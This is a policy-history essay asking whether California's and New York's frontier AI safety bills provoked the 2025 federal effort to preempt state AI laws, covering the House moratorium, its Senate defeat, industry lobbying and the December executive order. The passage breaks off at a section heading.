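# Whether state frontier AI bills provoked the 2025 federal push to override state AI laws

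## The events of 2024 and 2025, and what "provoked" can mean

In 2025 Republicans in Congress and the White House tried several times to stop US states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years (the moratorium). The Senate removed it in July. House Republican leaders considered another attempt in November, and on 11 December President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 (the December order), which directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and withhold funds from states that have them. These attempts make up the preemption push, named for federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject.

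The states had been legislating on AI for several purposes. A frontier bill puts safety, reporting or liability duties on developers of the most powerful AI models because of catastrophic risk, such as help with building a biological weapon. An algorithmic discrimination law aims to stop automated systems from treating protected groups worse in decisions such as hiring or lending. One explanation of the federal push to override state AI laws is that the campaign for frontier bills in the state capitals alarmed the industry and its allies, who then went after state AI law in general. If that is right, anyone who seeks safety rules in the states has to weigh the backlash as a drawback. If the push had other causes and would have come anyway, the drawback is much smaller.

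### Four state measures

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which in the main case meant models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down fully, and write and follow a safety protocol. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the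 state attorney general. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or threatened public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing that trained the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. Under a one-sentence section near the end, the chapter would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it.

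Both houses passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that its thresholds measured a model's size and ignored whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) lists more of the opponents' complaints. They called the bill alarmist and bad for competitiveness, and warned that it would encroach on the federal government's national security responsibilities and lead to a tangle of overlapping state rules. The warning about overlapping rules is an early form of the patchwork argument, the claim that many differing state laws cost companies more than one national rule would, so people were already using that argument against a frontier bill by the autumn of 2024.

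SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the first. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the shutdown capability, the compulsory audit and the ban on releasing dangerous models. Its main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. Such a company must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. Developers of any size that cross the computing threshold have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law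 protects employees who report dangers. It also preempts city and county rules adopted from 2025 onward on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) was similarly softened, within a single bill. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced it in March 2025 and the legislature passed it in June. That version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing and barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted something closer to California's law. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed it on 19 December 2025, eight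 days after the December order, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments adopt SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, or $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will make the detailed rules, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

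The Colorado AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, instead concerns "high-risk" systems. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a system as high-risk if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a decision about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The definition does not depend on computing power or revenue, and even a spreadsheet counts if it is a substantial factor in the decision. Both the developer of such a system and the business that uses it must take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the act defines as unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. The legislature's summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists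 the steps that earn a business the legal presumption that it took such care, including an impact assessment, notice to the person affected, and a chance to appeal, with human review where feasible. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Its duties were to begin on 1 February 2026, but Colorado rewrote the act that year.

The frontier laws and the Colorado act therefore burden very different companies. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on a few developers with large revenues. The Colorado act applies to any firm doing business in the state that uses AI to screen job applicants or price loans, and to the vendors that sell it the software. A lobbying campaign against the frontier laws need not have the same members as one against the Colorado act, and a campaign against both could draw money and complaints from two separate groups.

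### The federal attempts

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". It can be express, where the words of a federal statute or regulation displace state law, or implied, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills by simple majority, without the sixty votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster. The moratorium was an attempt at express preemption through reconciliation. The December order is weaker because an executive order does not itself override state law. Trump used it to direct government lawyers to argue that existing federal law displaces state AI laws, and to put states' federal funding at risk.

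The main federal events of 2025 ran as follows.

- 11 May: Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released their part of the budget bill. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025) records the release of the text, which contained the moratorium as section 43201(c).
- 14 May: the committee approved the provision by 29 votes to 24, as reported by Bracy, in *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. Two days later the House Budget Committee voted the whole budget bill down, a setback that lasted less than a week.
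- 22 May: the House passed the budget bill by 215 to 214. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* notes that the final text exempted state laws with criminal penalties.
- June: Senator Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on broadband funding.
- 1 July: the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, and Trump signed the budget law without it on 4 July.
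- July: the administration published its AI Action Plan, which, in the account of Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025), emphasised more federal pressure on state AI rules.
- 17 and 18 November: news broke that House Republican leaders were considering the annual defence bill as a vehicle for preemption, and Trump backed the idea the next day, as the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, recounts.
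- November: the White House circulated a draft executive order.
- 11 December: Trump signed the December order. It created a litigation task force in the Justice Department and restricted broadband grants to states with laws that the administration judges too burdensome, as Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting 'cumbersome' state AI regulation* (2025) reported.

The 215 House votes of 22 May are weak evidence of members' views on AI, because members were voting on the president's whole budget, and the moratorium was one subsection of it. When senators voted on the moratorium alone, only one of the 100 voted to keep it.

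On 11 May 2025, no state had a frontier AI law. SB 1047 had been vetoed seven months earlier, SB 53 would not be signed for more than four months, and New York's legislature had not yet voted on the RAISE Act. The Colorado act was a year old, and its duties were due to begin in less than nine months. By 11 December, SB 53 was law and three weeks from taking effect, and the RAISE Act had passed and was waiting for Hochul's decision. So the frontier bills could easily have mattered more to the federal measure in December than to the one in May.

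### Trigger, target and stated reason

"Frontier bills provoked the push" can mean at least three things. The bills may have been its trigger, meaning that the push would not have begun when it did without them. They may have been its target, meaning that a federal measure was written to stop them. Or they may have been its stated reason, the justification that backers gave in public, which may differ from their motive. These claims are easy to confuse because a single event can be all three at once, though it can also be only one of them.

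In a hypothetical state, the town of Alder is drafting a rule on large bakery ovens because it fears a rare but terrible fire. The town of Birch already has a rule on how bakeries hire. The state legislature then passes a law that forbids towns to enforce rules on bakeries. Did Alder provoke the state law?

Suppose the bakers' association had never thought about the legislature until its members read Alder's draft, and they hired a lobbyist that week. Alder's council then dropped the draft. The lobbyist found that Birch's hiring rule was the one costing members money, wrote the ban to stop Birch, and spoke to legislators only about that rule. Alder's draft would have triggered the ban, even though the ban was not aimed at Alder and nobody mentioned ovens in defending it.

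In a different version of the story, the association has wanted a ban for years, and an election now gives it the friendly majority it was waiting for. While the lobbyist is drafting the ban, Alder adopts its oven rule, and the lobbyist adds the word "ovens" to make sure the ban covers it. In public the sponsors complain about paperwork in forty towns. Alder is a target of this ban, but the ban would have come in the same month without Alder's rule.

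Or suppose Birch's hiring rule prompted the ban and was its target, but voters liked that rule. So the sponsors went on the radio and mocked Alder's draft oven rule, even though Alder's council had already voted it down. Alder's draft would then be only the stated reason for the ban.

Not all of the actual bills fit all three roles. After the veto, SB 1047 imposed no duties for a moratorium to suspend, so it could have been a target only in the loose sense that federal drafters wanted to prevent another bill like it. It could still have been a trigger, or an example used to persuade colleagues. SB 53, as a signed law, could be a target of the December order, but it cannot have triggered the House text published in May. A ban broad enough to cover every state AI law would also cover the frontier bills, whether or not its drafters were targeting them.

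A weaker claim is that the bills only made the push more likely. Suppose Alder's state had a 40 percent chance of passing the ban that year if Alder drafted no rule, and a 60 percent chance if it did. Alder drafts its rule and the ban passes. Assuming a draft never puts legislators off a ban, 40 out of 60 such bans would have passed anyway, so the chance that the draft made the difference is 20 in 60, or one in three. A council deciding whether to draft a rule should look at the 20 points of added risk, while a historian asking afterwards whether Alder was to blame needs the one-in-three figure. These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the two questions are different whatever the numbers are.

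### Five tests and how each can mislead

Timing is the easiest test. An event can't provoke something that came before it, so the signing of SB 53 can't have provoked the May text. Dates are much weaker evidence that an earlier event did provoke a later one. The signing date may be the wrong one to check, because companies also react when a legislator introduces a bill or when they hear that one is coming.

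The congressional calendar also makes the timing hard to interpret. On 10 April 2025 the House adopted a budget resolution that instructed the Energy and Commerce Committee to find at least $880 billion in deficit reduction. The committee then scheduled its drafting session for 13 May, according to its staff memorandum, *Full Committee Markup on May 13, 2025* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2025). Any AI provision that Republicans hoped to pass without Democratic votes had to appear around then. After the Senate vote, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that another attempt would need either a second reconciliation bill or a bipartisan compromise, and thought the compromise particularly unlikely. The date of the House text may therefore reflect when a suitable bill became available and reveal little about what provoked the provision.

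The scope of a federal text is evidence about its target. A ban on state rules for models above some computing threshold would point to the frontier bills, and one on state rules for automated hiring decisions would point to Colorado's law. The House text covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, so it fits either reading. Its breadth may not reflect any particular target, since a drafter may write broadly to save time or to preempt laws that no state has yet thought of.

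The wording of a federal proposal can also reflect procedure. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that mainly concern non-budget policy out of Senate reconciliation bills, and Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* describes how Cruz recast the ban as a funding condition to satisfy it, so the new form is not a sign of a new purpose. Exemptions can be hard to interpret too. The signed December order, unlike the draft, exempts state child safety laws, certain laws on data centres, and states' own purchase and use of AI, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation* reports. The White House may never have objected to state action in these areas, or it may have added the exemptions to quiet objectors such as Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had fought the Senate version partly over child safety.

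The most plentiful evidence is what backers of the federal push said about their reasons, but sponsors give the reason that wins votes. The same sponsor may emphasize a discrimination law to conservative colleagues and liability for frontier models to technology executives. The veto of SB 1047 shows how far a stated reason can differ from a suspected motive. Newsom's veto message faulted the bill's thresholds, while Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributed the veto to objections from the tech industry, and both explanations may be true.

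Even a sincere statement can be too vague to show what provoked the federal push. On signing the December order, Trump explained that companies need one source of approval. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) quotes him as saying, "They can't go to California, New York and various other places." California and New York were the two states with a frontier bill signed or awaiting signature, but they are also large states with plenty of other AI legislation. His remark was about the number of authorities, which is the patchwork argument again. Statements are stronger evidence when they name a law, when the speaker gains nothing by making them, or when they come from before the fight began.

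Later enforcement offers a check on what people claimed in 2025. Lawsuits take time and lawyers, so the federal government's choice of which state laws to challenge is some evidence of its priorities. But litigators pick the cases they expect to win, and they may prefer a law that is about to take effect. They have little reason to hurry against the RAISE Act, which does not bind anyone until 2027. Legislators had also softened it before it became final, and OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers it covers, expressed support for it. If no suit against it follows, it could equally be that frontier bills were never a target, or that they were a target in 2025 and states had removed the parts the industry minded most. The officials who decide on lawsuits in 2026 may also not be the people who wrote the House text.

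The remaining test is to ask whether the House text would still have appeared in May 2025 without the frontier bills, then without the Colorado act, and then without the sheer number of state bills, keeping everything else in place each time. Nobody can run this experiment, so the answer has to rely on comparisons, most obviously with consumer data privacy. As MultiState's *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* points out, companies spent years pushing for a federal privacy law to replace differing state laws. No frontier bill was involved, so the industry's wish for preemption clearly does not depend on one. Those efforts failed, however, whereas the AI moratorium passed the House within two weeks of its publication. The privacy case is therefore good evidence that the industry would have wanted preemption without the frontier bills, but much weaker evidence that the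 moratorium would have moved as quickly without them.

This test goes wrong when causes overlap. If Alder's draft and Birch's rule would each have been enough to bring on the ban, removing only one changes nothing, so neither appears to be a cause unless both are removed together. If the ban needed both, removing either one prevents it, so each gets all of the blame and the shares add up to 200 percent. The frontier bills are also hard to remove one at a time, because SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, and Hochul used SB 53 as the model for the final RAISE Act. Without SB 1047, 2025 might have brought no SB 53 and a different RAISE Act, or a stronger California bill from another senator who had not seen an earlier one fail.

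## Where the idea of a moratorium came from

Early advocates proposed a moratorium on AI regulation almost a year before the House committee published its moratorium text on 11 May 2025. They wrote about which state laws worried them before they had a federal bill to defend.

### The first proposal

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank that promotes free markets and limited government, proposed the moratorium on 29 May 2024 in a short paper, *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. He argued that Congress should temporarily halt new federal and state AI regulation. The moratorium would bar any new general-purpose AI regulator, licensing requirements for AI systems and open-ended liability for algorithms. Federal law would also preempt state and local rules that interfered with a national market. Existing laws, such as those on civil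 rights and consumer protection, would still apply to AI.

Thierer expected the pause to help small companies and open-source developers most, and to give officials time to learn which problems needed rules. He wanted exceptions for fields that states traditionally regulate, including education, insurance and law enforcement, but conceded that the boundary would be hard to draw because AI touches almost every field.

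Thierer cited more than 700 federal and state proposals, over 100 of them in Congress, to show that the problem was large. He used the Colorado act, then twelve days old, to argue that the problem had already arrived, and he quoted the governor's doubts about the law he had just signed. He presented California's frontier bill, SB 1047, as a coming threat that would put "onerous restrictions" on frontier models and create a new bureaucracy to administer them. He also accused state lawmakers of legislating from "dystopian sci-fi plots", a charge that fits SB 1047, a bill about mass-casualty weapons, much better than it fits Colorado's law on job applications.

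The 1998 Internet Tax Freedom Act addressed a different doubt, whether Congress could impose such a moratorium at all. It barred states and localities from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on online commerce and from taxing internet access, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. Thierer also cited a 2004 act that limited federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight while the market was young. The internet act is a good precedent for overriding the states to protect a new technology, but a poor guide to scope, because a ban on certain taxes is much easier to define than a ban on regulating AI. Its history also suggests that a temporary moratorium may become permanent.

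The plan is hard to match to one law. Its bans on new AI regulators and open-ended liability would have applied directly to SB 1047, while its carve-outs for education and insurance would have left states some room in two of the fields that Colorado's act covers. The plan's scope therefore fits the frontier bill a little better, although Thierer put Colorado first among his examples.

The dates slightly favor Colorado's act as the prompt for Thierer's moratorium paper. Three days after Governor Jared Polis signed the act, Thierer published the R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, which was almost entirely about it. He complained that Congress had done nothing and predicted copycat bills in other states. Nine days later, he proposed a remedy for Congress to adopt. But SB 1047 was advancing in California in the same weeks, and an advocate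 watching both states could have written the same paper on the same day in response to either one, so the dates can't settle which prompted it.

Thierer objected to state AI rules before either of these two laws. On 21 January 2024 he published an article in *The Hill* titled *State and local meddling threatens to undermine the AI revolution*. Senator Wiener had not yet introduced SB 1047, and Polis's signature was almost four months away. The two laws may explain why Thierer proposed a moratorium in May 2024, but he already wanted the states to keep out of AI regulation. He took the moratorium to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on 4 June, and cited the January article in a footnote to his written testimony, Thierer (2024), *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*. He named no state AI law in the body of the testimony, though he attached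 the May paper.

### The governor who asked Congress to step in

Polis, a Democrat, gave opponents of state regulation some of their best arguments. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that he signed the Colorado act "with reservations" after the Consumer Technology Association and other industry groups had urged him to reject it. In his letter to legislators, he objected that the act regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, while discrimination laws usually concern intentional conduct. He also feared that its reporting duties would create "a complex compliance regime" that discouraged innovation and competition.

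He urged the state legislature to refine the act before it took effect in 2026, and he asked Congress for "a needed cohesive federal approach" that would limit and preempt differing state requirements. According to Mayer Brown (2024), he wanted the legislature to amend the act if federal preemption did not come. He accepted that someone should protect consumers from discrimination by AI, but he thought the federal government was better placed to do it. The libertarian Reason Foundation later quoted this view with approval.

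Polis was therefore asking for federal rules to replace state ones, which goes further than a pause on state rules. By May 2025, according to Inside Global Tech, he had also expressed support for a moratorium of two to four years to give Congress time to establish a federal framework. The House text proposed ten years.

Governor Jared Polis's 2024 letter is strong evidence in some respects, because he named a specific law, wrote a year before the House text, and criticised a bill he was signing. But he may also have benefited politically. Signing the bill while criticising it could satisfy its sponsors and reassure the companies that opposed it, and he risked nothing by appealing to Congress. Whatever his motive, the letter was about a discrimination law and not catastrophic risk or frontier models, so at least one early call for preemption arose independently of SB 1047.

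Business groups were quick to use the letter. On 10 June 2024 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said that it sounded more like a veto, and presented it as a warning to other states. Thierer was still quoting the letter in April 2025.

### SB 1047 and the House task force

During the fight over California's SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, AI developers also called for federal rather than state rules. In August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote a letter opposing the bill. He argued that it could slow progress and drive companies out of the state, and that AI should be governed by federal policy rather than "a patchwork of state laws", as quoted in Techyes' *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*. Wiener replied that his bill only asked large laboratories to do the testing they had already promised to do.

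James Erwin, who handled federal telecommunications policy at the anti-tax group Americans for Tax Reform, went further in The Washington Times (2024) on 21 September, eight days before Newsom's veto. Erwin discussed SB 1047 first, then an Illinois law on the use of AI in hiring, and did not mention Colorado. Erwin considered the California bill more destructive because so much of the technology industry is in California that rules made there could affect the whole country. Like Thierer, Erwin took the 1998 internet tax act as the model, noting that it had begun as a three-year moratorium. Erwin argued that Congress could claim exclusive authority over AI development and then choose not to regulate it.

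SB 1047 led Kwon and Erwin to call for federal preemption, or at least gave them their best occasion to do so. Neither call got far in Congress that year. The House's bipartisan task force on AI, led by California Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, published a 273-page report in December 2024. Colorado Politics (2024) covered the report's passage on preemption and mentioned Colorado among the states that had already passed AI legislation.

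The task force discussed a fixed-term moratorium on state regulation, during which policymakers could gather evidence on the costs and benefits of AI and of regulating it. But it recommended only further study of preemption, as Thierer complained in Frazier, Thierer and Patja's *Lawfare* podcast *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report* (2024). He had testified to the task force in favour of ceiling preemption, which bars states from requiring more than the federal standard, whereas floor preemption lets them go further. He described "a very icy reception". Obernolte had wanted some form of preemption from the start, Lieu had some sympathy, and few others were interested. Thierer had not seen any mention of preemption in the more than 100 AI bills pending in that Congress.

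His account of the state threat had shifted by then. He thought Newsom's veto had paused the argument over existential risk and moved it back to the federal level. In 2025 he feared that the states would produce a series of small copies of the European Union's AI Act, with compulsory impact assessments, which describes the Colorado model.

It is hard to argue that either SB 1047 or the Colorado act provoked the federal push on its own. By December 2024 the fight over SB 1047 had ended and the Colorado act was seven months old. Advocates had made every main argument for a moratorium, but most members of Congress who heard them were not persuaded. Five months later a House committee approved one. Neither state measure had changed much in that time, so the shift must have had other causes. Republicans took control of the Senate and the White House in January, which allowed them to pass a budget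 bill without Democratic votes. State legislators introduced hundreds more AI bills, including new frontier bills in several states. The Chinese company DeepSeek also released a model in January that alarmed American policymakers, and advocates of preemption began to cite it almost at once.

### What companies and investors asked for in early 2025

On 4 February, Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm with many AI investments, argued in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025) that Congress should make any laws on the design, construction and performance of AI models, and that states should go on enforcing their existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights, antitrust and crime. Perault's concern was the cost of complying with different state rules. A large company can assign lawyers and engineers to each state's rules, while a startup may have no lawyer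 at all. If a few states regulated models differently, developers would slow down and users might turn to Chinese products. Perault saw DeepSeek as evidence that this was already happening.

Perault named no state AI law, but the line between building models and using them suggests that the firm most minded frontier bills, which regulate how developers build and test models. Colorado's act, which binds both vendors and users, falls on both sides of the line. Perault also mentioned the House task force's option of a temporary moratorium, writing that it would establish a national approach while the technology was young and still let the states regulate later. So although the task force had not recommended a moratorium, its report helped keep the idea under discussion.

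The White House then asked the public to suggest, by 15 March, what its planned AI Action Plan should include. It received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*, and Google and OpenAI both asked for federal policy to preempt state laws. Just Security listed preemption among the main themes shared by submissions from a group that also included Anthropic, business associations and research centres.

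OpenAI's submission is the most specific of them. On 13 March, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, proposed that companies that chose to work with the federal government would give it access to their models and share what they learned about risks. In exchange, they would get relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. The relief would include liability protections and preemption of state rules on "frontier model security (e.g., CA SB 1047)". Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress.

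Lehane named only one state measure, SB 1047. Newsom had already vetoed it, so Lehane was citing it as an example of the kind of law to prevent. His request still supports the claim that frontier bills provoked the push, because a leading developer was asking the administration for protection against such bills two months before the House text appeared.

The rest of the submission is broader. Lehane complained of state laws "modeled on the European Union's regulation of AI", which American companies would have to obey and Chinese ones could more easily evade. Critics usually made the EU comparison about Colorado-style bills. The figure of 781 covered AI bills of every kind. An official reading the submission could have come away worried about SB 1047, Colorado or the number of bills. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was asking for protection from state-level AI bills in general, and noted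 how often the company invoked China and DeepSeek.

Andreessen Horowitz sent its own submission the same week. In its published summary, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, the firm asked for federal leadership over a "national AI model market" and opposed requirements on developers that rested on "speculative fear". It again named no state law. "Speculative fear" sounds like a complaint about catastrophic-risk bills, but the summary doesn't confirm that.

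OpenAI wanted protection for firms that joined a federal programme, and Andreessen Horowitz wanted Congress to regulate models while states kept policing harmful conduct. Both requests left room for state action that the general ban the House later passed would have stopped. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), a commentary of 31 March, predicted that OpenAI's request would set off the most important AI policy debate of the year.

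### The privacy inquiry

House Energy and Commerce, the committee that wrote the moratorium, was meanwhile working on data privacy. On 12 February its chair, the Kentucky Republican Brett Guthrie, announced a working group on a federal privacy law. According to Mondaq, the group's members were all Republicans and included Obernolte, the lawmaker most receptive to Thierer the year before.

On 21 February the House Energy and Commerce Committee's privacy working group invited comments through its *Privacy Working Group Request For Information* (2025). The document is mostly about matters such as what counts as personal information and who should enforce a federal law, but one short section concerns AI. There the group observed that most state privacy laws regulate AI through "automated decision-making" requirements, and that a growing number of states were passing or considering separate AI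 laws. The group's only question in that section was how a federal privacy law should account for these state frameworks.

The only state AI rules the working group described were those governing automated decisions about people, a category that includes the Colorado act. It did not mention frontier models or catastrophic risk. The later House text covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models. This is some evidence that the committee came to state AI law through privacy and automated decisions, but it is limited, since a privacy inquiry would naturally ask about such decisions whatever its members thought of SB 1047.

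Guthrie's own remarks do little to show whether frontier AI bills were his concern. At a *Washington Post* event on 25 March, he warned that regulating "like Europe or California regulates" would make the country uncompetitive with China. California's legislature had passed SB 1047, but the state also had the best-known state privacy law and dozens of other AI bills, and he did not say which he meant.

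The replies to the inquiry do not show broad business demand for AI preemption. IAPP (2025) analysed 45 public comments and found that 35 supported ceiling preemption of state privacy laws, but only 20 percent supported preempting state AI laws. Those supporters included the Chamber of Commerce, which warned of a second patchwork alongside the one in privacy. The other comments opposed AI preemption or did not address it. Some replies were private, and organisations that did not mention AI preemption may not have opposed it. Still, many organisations that wanted Congress to override state privacy laws did not ask it to do the same for AI in the same letter.

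### Thierer's advice to the committee

Thierer's comment of 3 April 2025, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025), answered only the AI question. He reported that legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills in three months, compared with 743 in all of 2024. He wrote that Congress would ideally preempt state barriers to AI comprehensively, but he doubted that members could agree on what a federal framework should contain, so he offered the moratorium as an alternative.

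He said a moratorium should, "at a minimum", restrict state efforts to regulate the power or capabilities of large computing systems or frontier models. His example was SB 1047, which he said would have regulated activity well outside California and was "ripe for preemption or a moratorium". He noted similar bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, and said a wave of them would be "devastating". He said Congress should "also consider" how a moratorium could limit new AI discrimination laws, such as Colorado's.

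The passage, read on its own, puts frontier bills first. It went to the committee that published the House text 38 days later. No other document from before May 2025 ties frontier bills so closely to the drafting of the moratorium.

On a *Lawfare* podcast published two days before the comment, Frazier, Thierer and Patja's *Adam Thierer on the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2025), Thierer said that a moratorium on frontier rules would be comparatively easy to define. Congress could set a threshold of computing power (he suggested 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the figure in SB 1047) and hand models above it to a federal body. Discrimination laws were "a lot harder", because states would argue that civil rights and consumer protection were their business. "At a minimum" may therefore mean that frontier bills were the easiest to preempt, and not necessarily that he most wanted to stop them.

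He also had more to say against the discrimination laws in the comment itself, objecting to their paperwork, to loosely defined terms such as "consequential decisions" and "reasonable care", and to definitions that differed from state to state, sometimes for artificial intelligence itself. He ended that part by asking Congress to place a moratorium on them too. His complaint about SB 1047 was mainly that one state would govern an industry nationwide, while his complaint about Colorado-style laws was that many states would impose similar duties in incompatible forms. The patchwork argument fits the second complaint much better, because the first concerns a single law.

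The committee's drafters may not have taken the idea from Thierer. On the podcast he called the moratorium "my idea", but he had seen no bill in the new Congress with preemption language and was not sure one would come. After the House text appeared, he said he had floated the idea in 2024 but had written none of the bill's language, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. He praised the text as "an ambitious approach".

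The differences between his plan and the House provision support what he said. His plan would have restrained federal regulators as well as the states, with no fixed end date, whereas the House text bound only states and localities, for ten years. The drafters could have taken the general idea from the task force's report, from Obernolte, or from the internet tax act. If they did read Thierer's comment, they went beyond the minimum he proposed, since their text also covered automated decision systems.

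## What the House moratorium covered and how its backers defended it

The moratorium was one subsection of section 43201 of the House budget bill. The rest of the section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old federal computer systems with commercial AI. Under the version that the committee published on 11 May, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years after enactment. The ban therefore covered counties and cities as well as states. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025) that states could still have passed AI laws but would have had little reason to pass laws they could not enforce.

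### Three overlapping terms

The bill defined all three terms broadly. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) reproduces the definitions the House passed. An AI model is a software component that uses AI to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs. An AI system is any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs on AI, even in part. An automated decision system is any computational process that produces a simple result, such as a score or a recommendation, which takes the place of a person's decision or has a material effect on it. The process can be based on AI or machine learning, but also on statistical modelling or data analytics.

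Software can therefore count as an automated decision system without containing any AI. A lender's formula that turns income and payment history into a credit score would qualify. In *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), Goodwin expected this definition to affect oversight in finance, insurance, education and health care.

Cantwell's summary lists, by subject, state laws that she expected the ban to stop. The main ones follow, sorted by the bill's own terms, with the frontier bills added.

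- AI models: SB 1047, had Newsom signed it, and the later SB 53 and RAISE Act. California's law requiring developers to publish information about their training data fits here too, although it refers to generative AI systems.
- AI systems: the Colorado act, Utah's requirement that certain businesses tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI, California's rules on labelling AI-generated content, civil laws on deepfakes in election advertising, and Maryland's conditions on what AI its agencies may buy.
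- Automated decision systems: the Colorado act again, bans on rent-setting algorithms in Colorado and three cities, New York's rules on how state agencies use such tools, and the parts of 17 states' privacy laws that let consumers opt out of automated profiling.

The House text covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, and neither the frontier bills nor the Colorado act alone can explain that scope. A ban aimed only at frontier bills could have covered just AI models, perhaps those above a computing threshold like the one Thierer had suggested in April. It would not have needed "automated decision systems", because frontier bills don't deal with decisions about credit or job applications. A ban aimed only at the Colorado act would have needed "systems" but not "models", because the act applies to any software that helps make such decisions.

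TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, had already proposed a narrower ban. In its submission to the White House that spring, it asked for a moratorium on state legislation "related specifically to the development of frontier AI models" until the country had national standards, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. House Republicans wrote a much broader moratorium. Frontier bills may still have been among their targets, but the drafters either also wanted to stop laws on automated decisions or saw no reason to exempt them.

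The choice of terms is weaker evidence than it looks, because the definitions overlap. A chatbot built on a frontier model is an AI system, and so is nearly any modern program for screening job applicants. The drafters could have stopped most of the laws on Cantwell's list with "AI systems" alone, and may have added the other two terms as a precaution. The spending part of section 43201 uses the same three terms, directing the Commerce Department to buy commercial AI systems and automated decision systems and to adopt AI models that make it more efficient. The drafters may have written the moratorium's list to match.

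### The exceptions and the late changes

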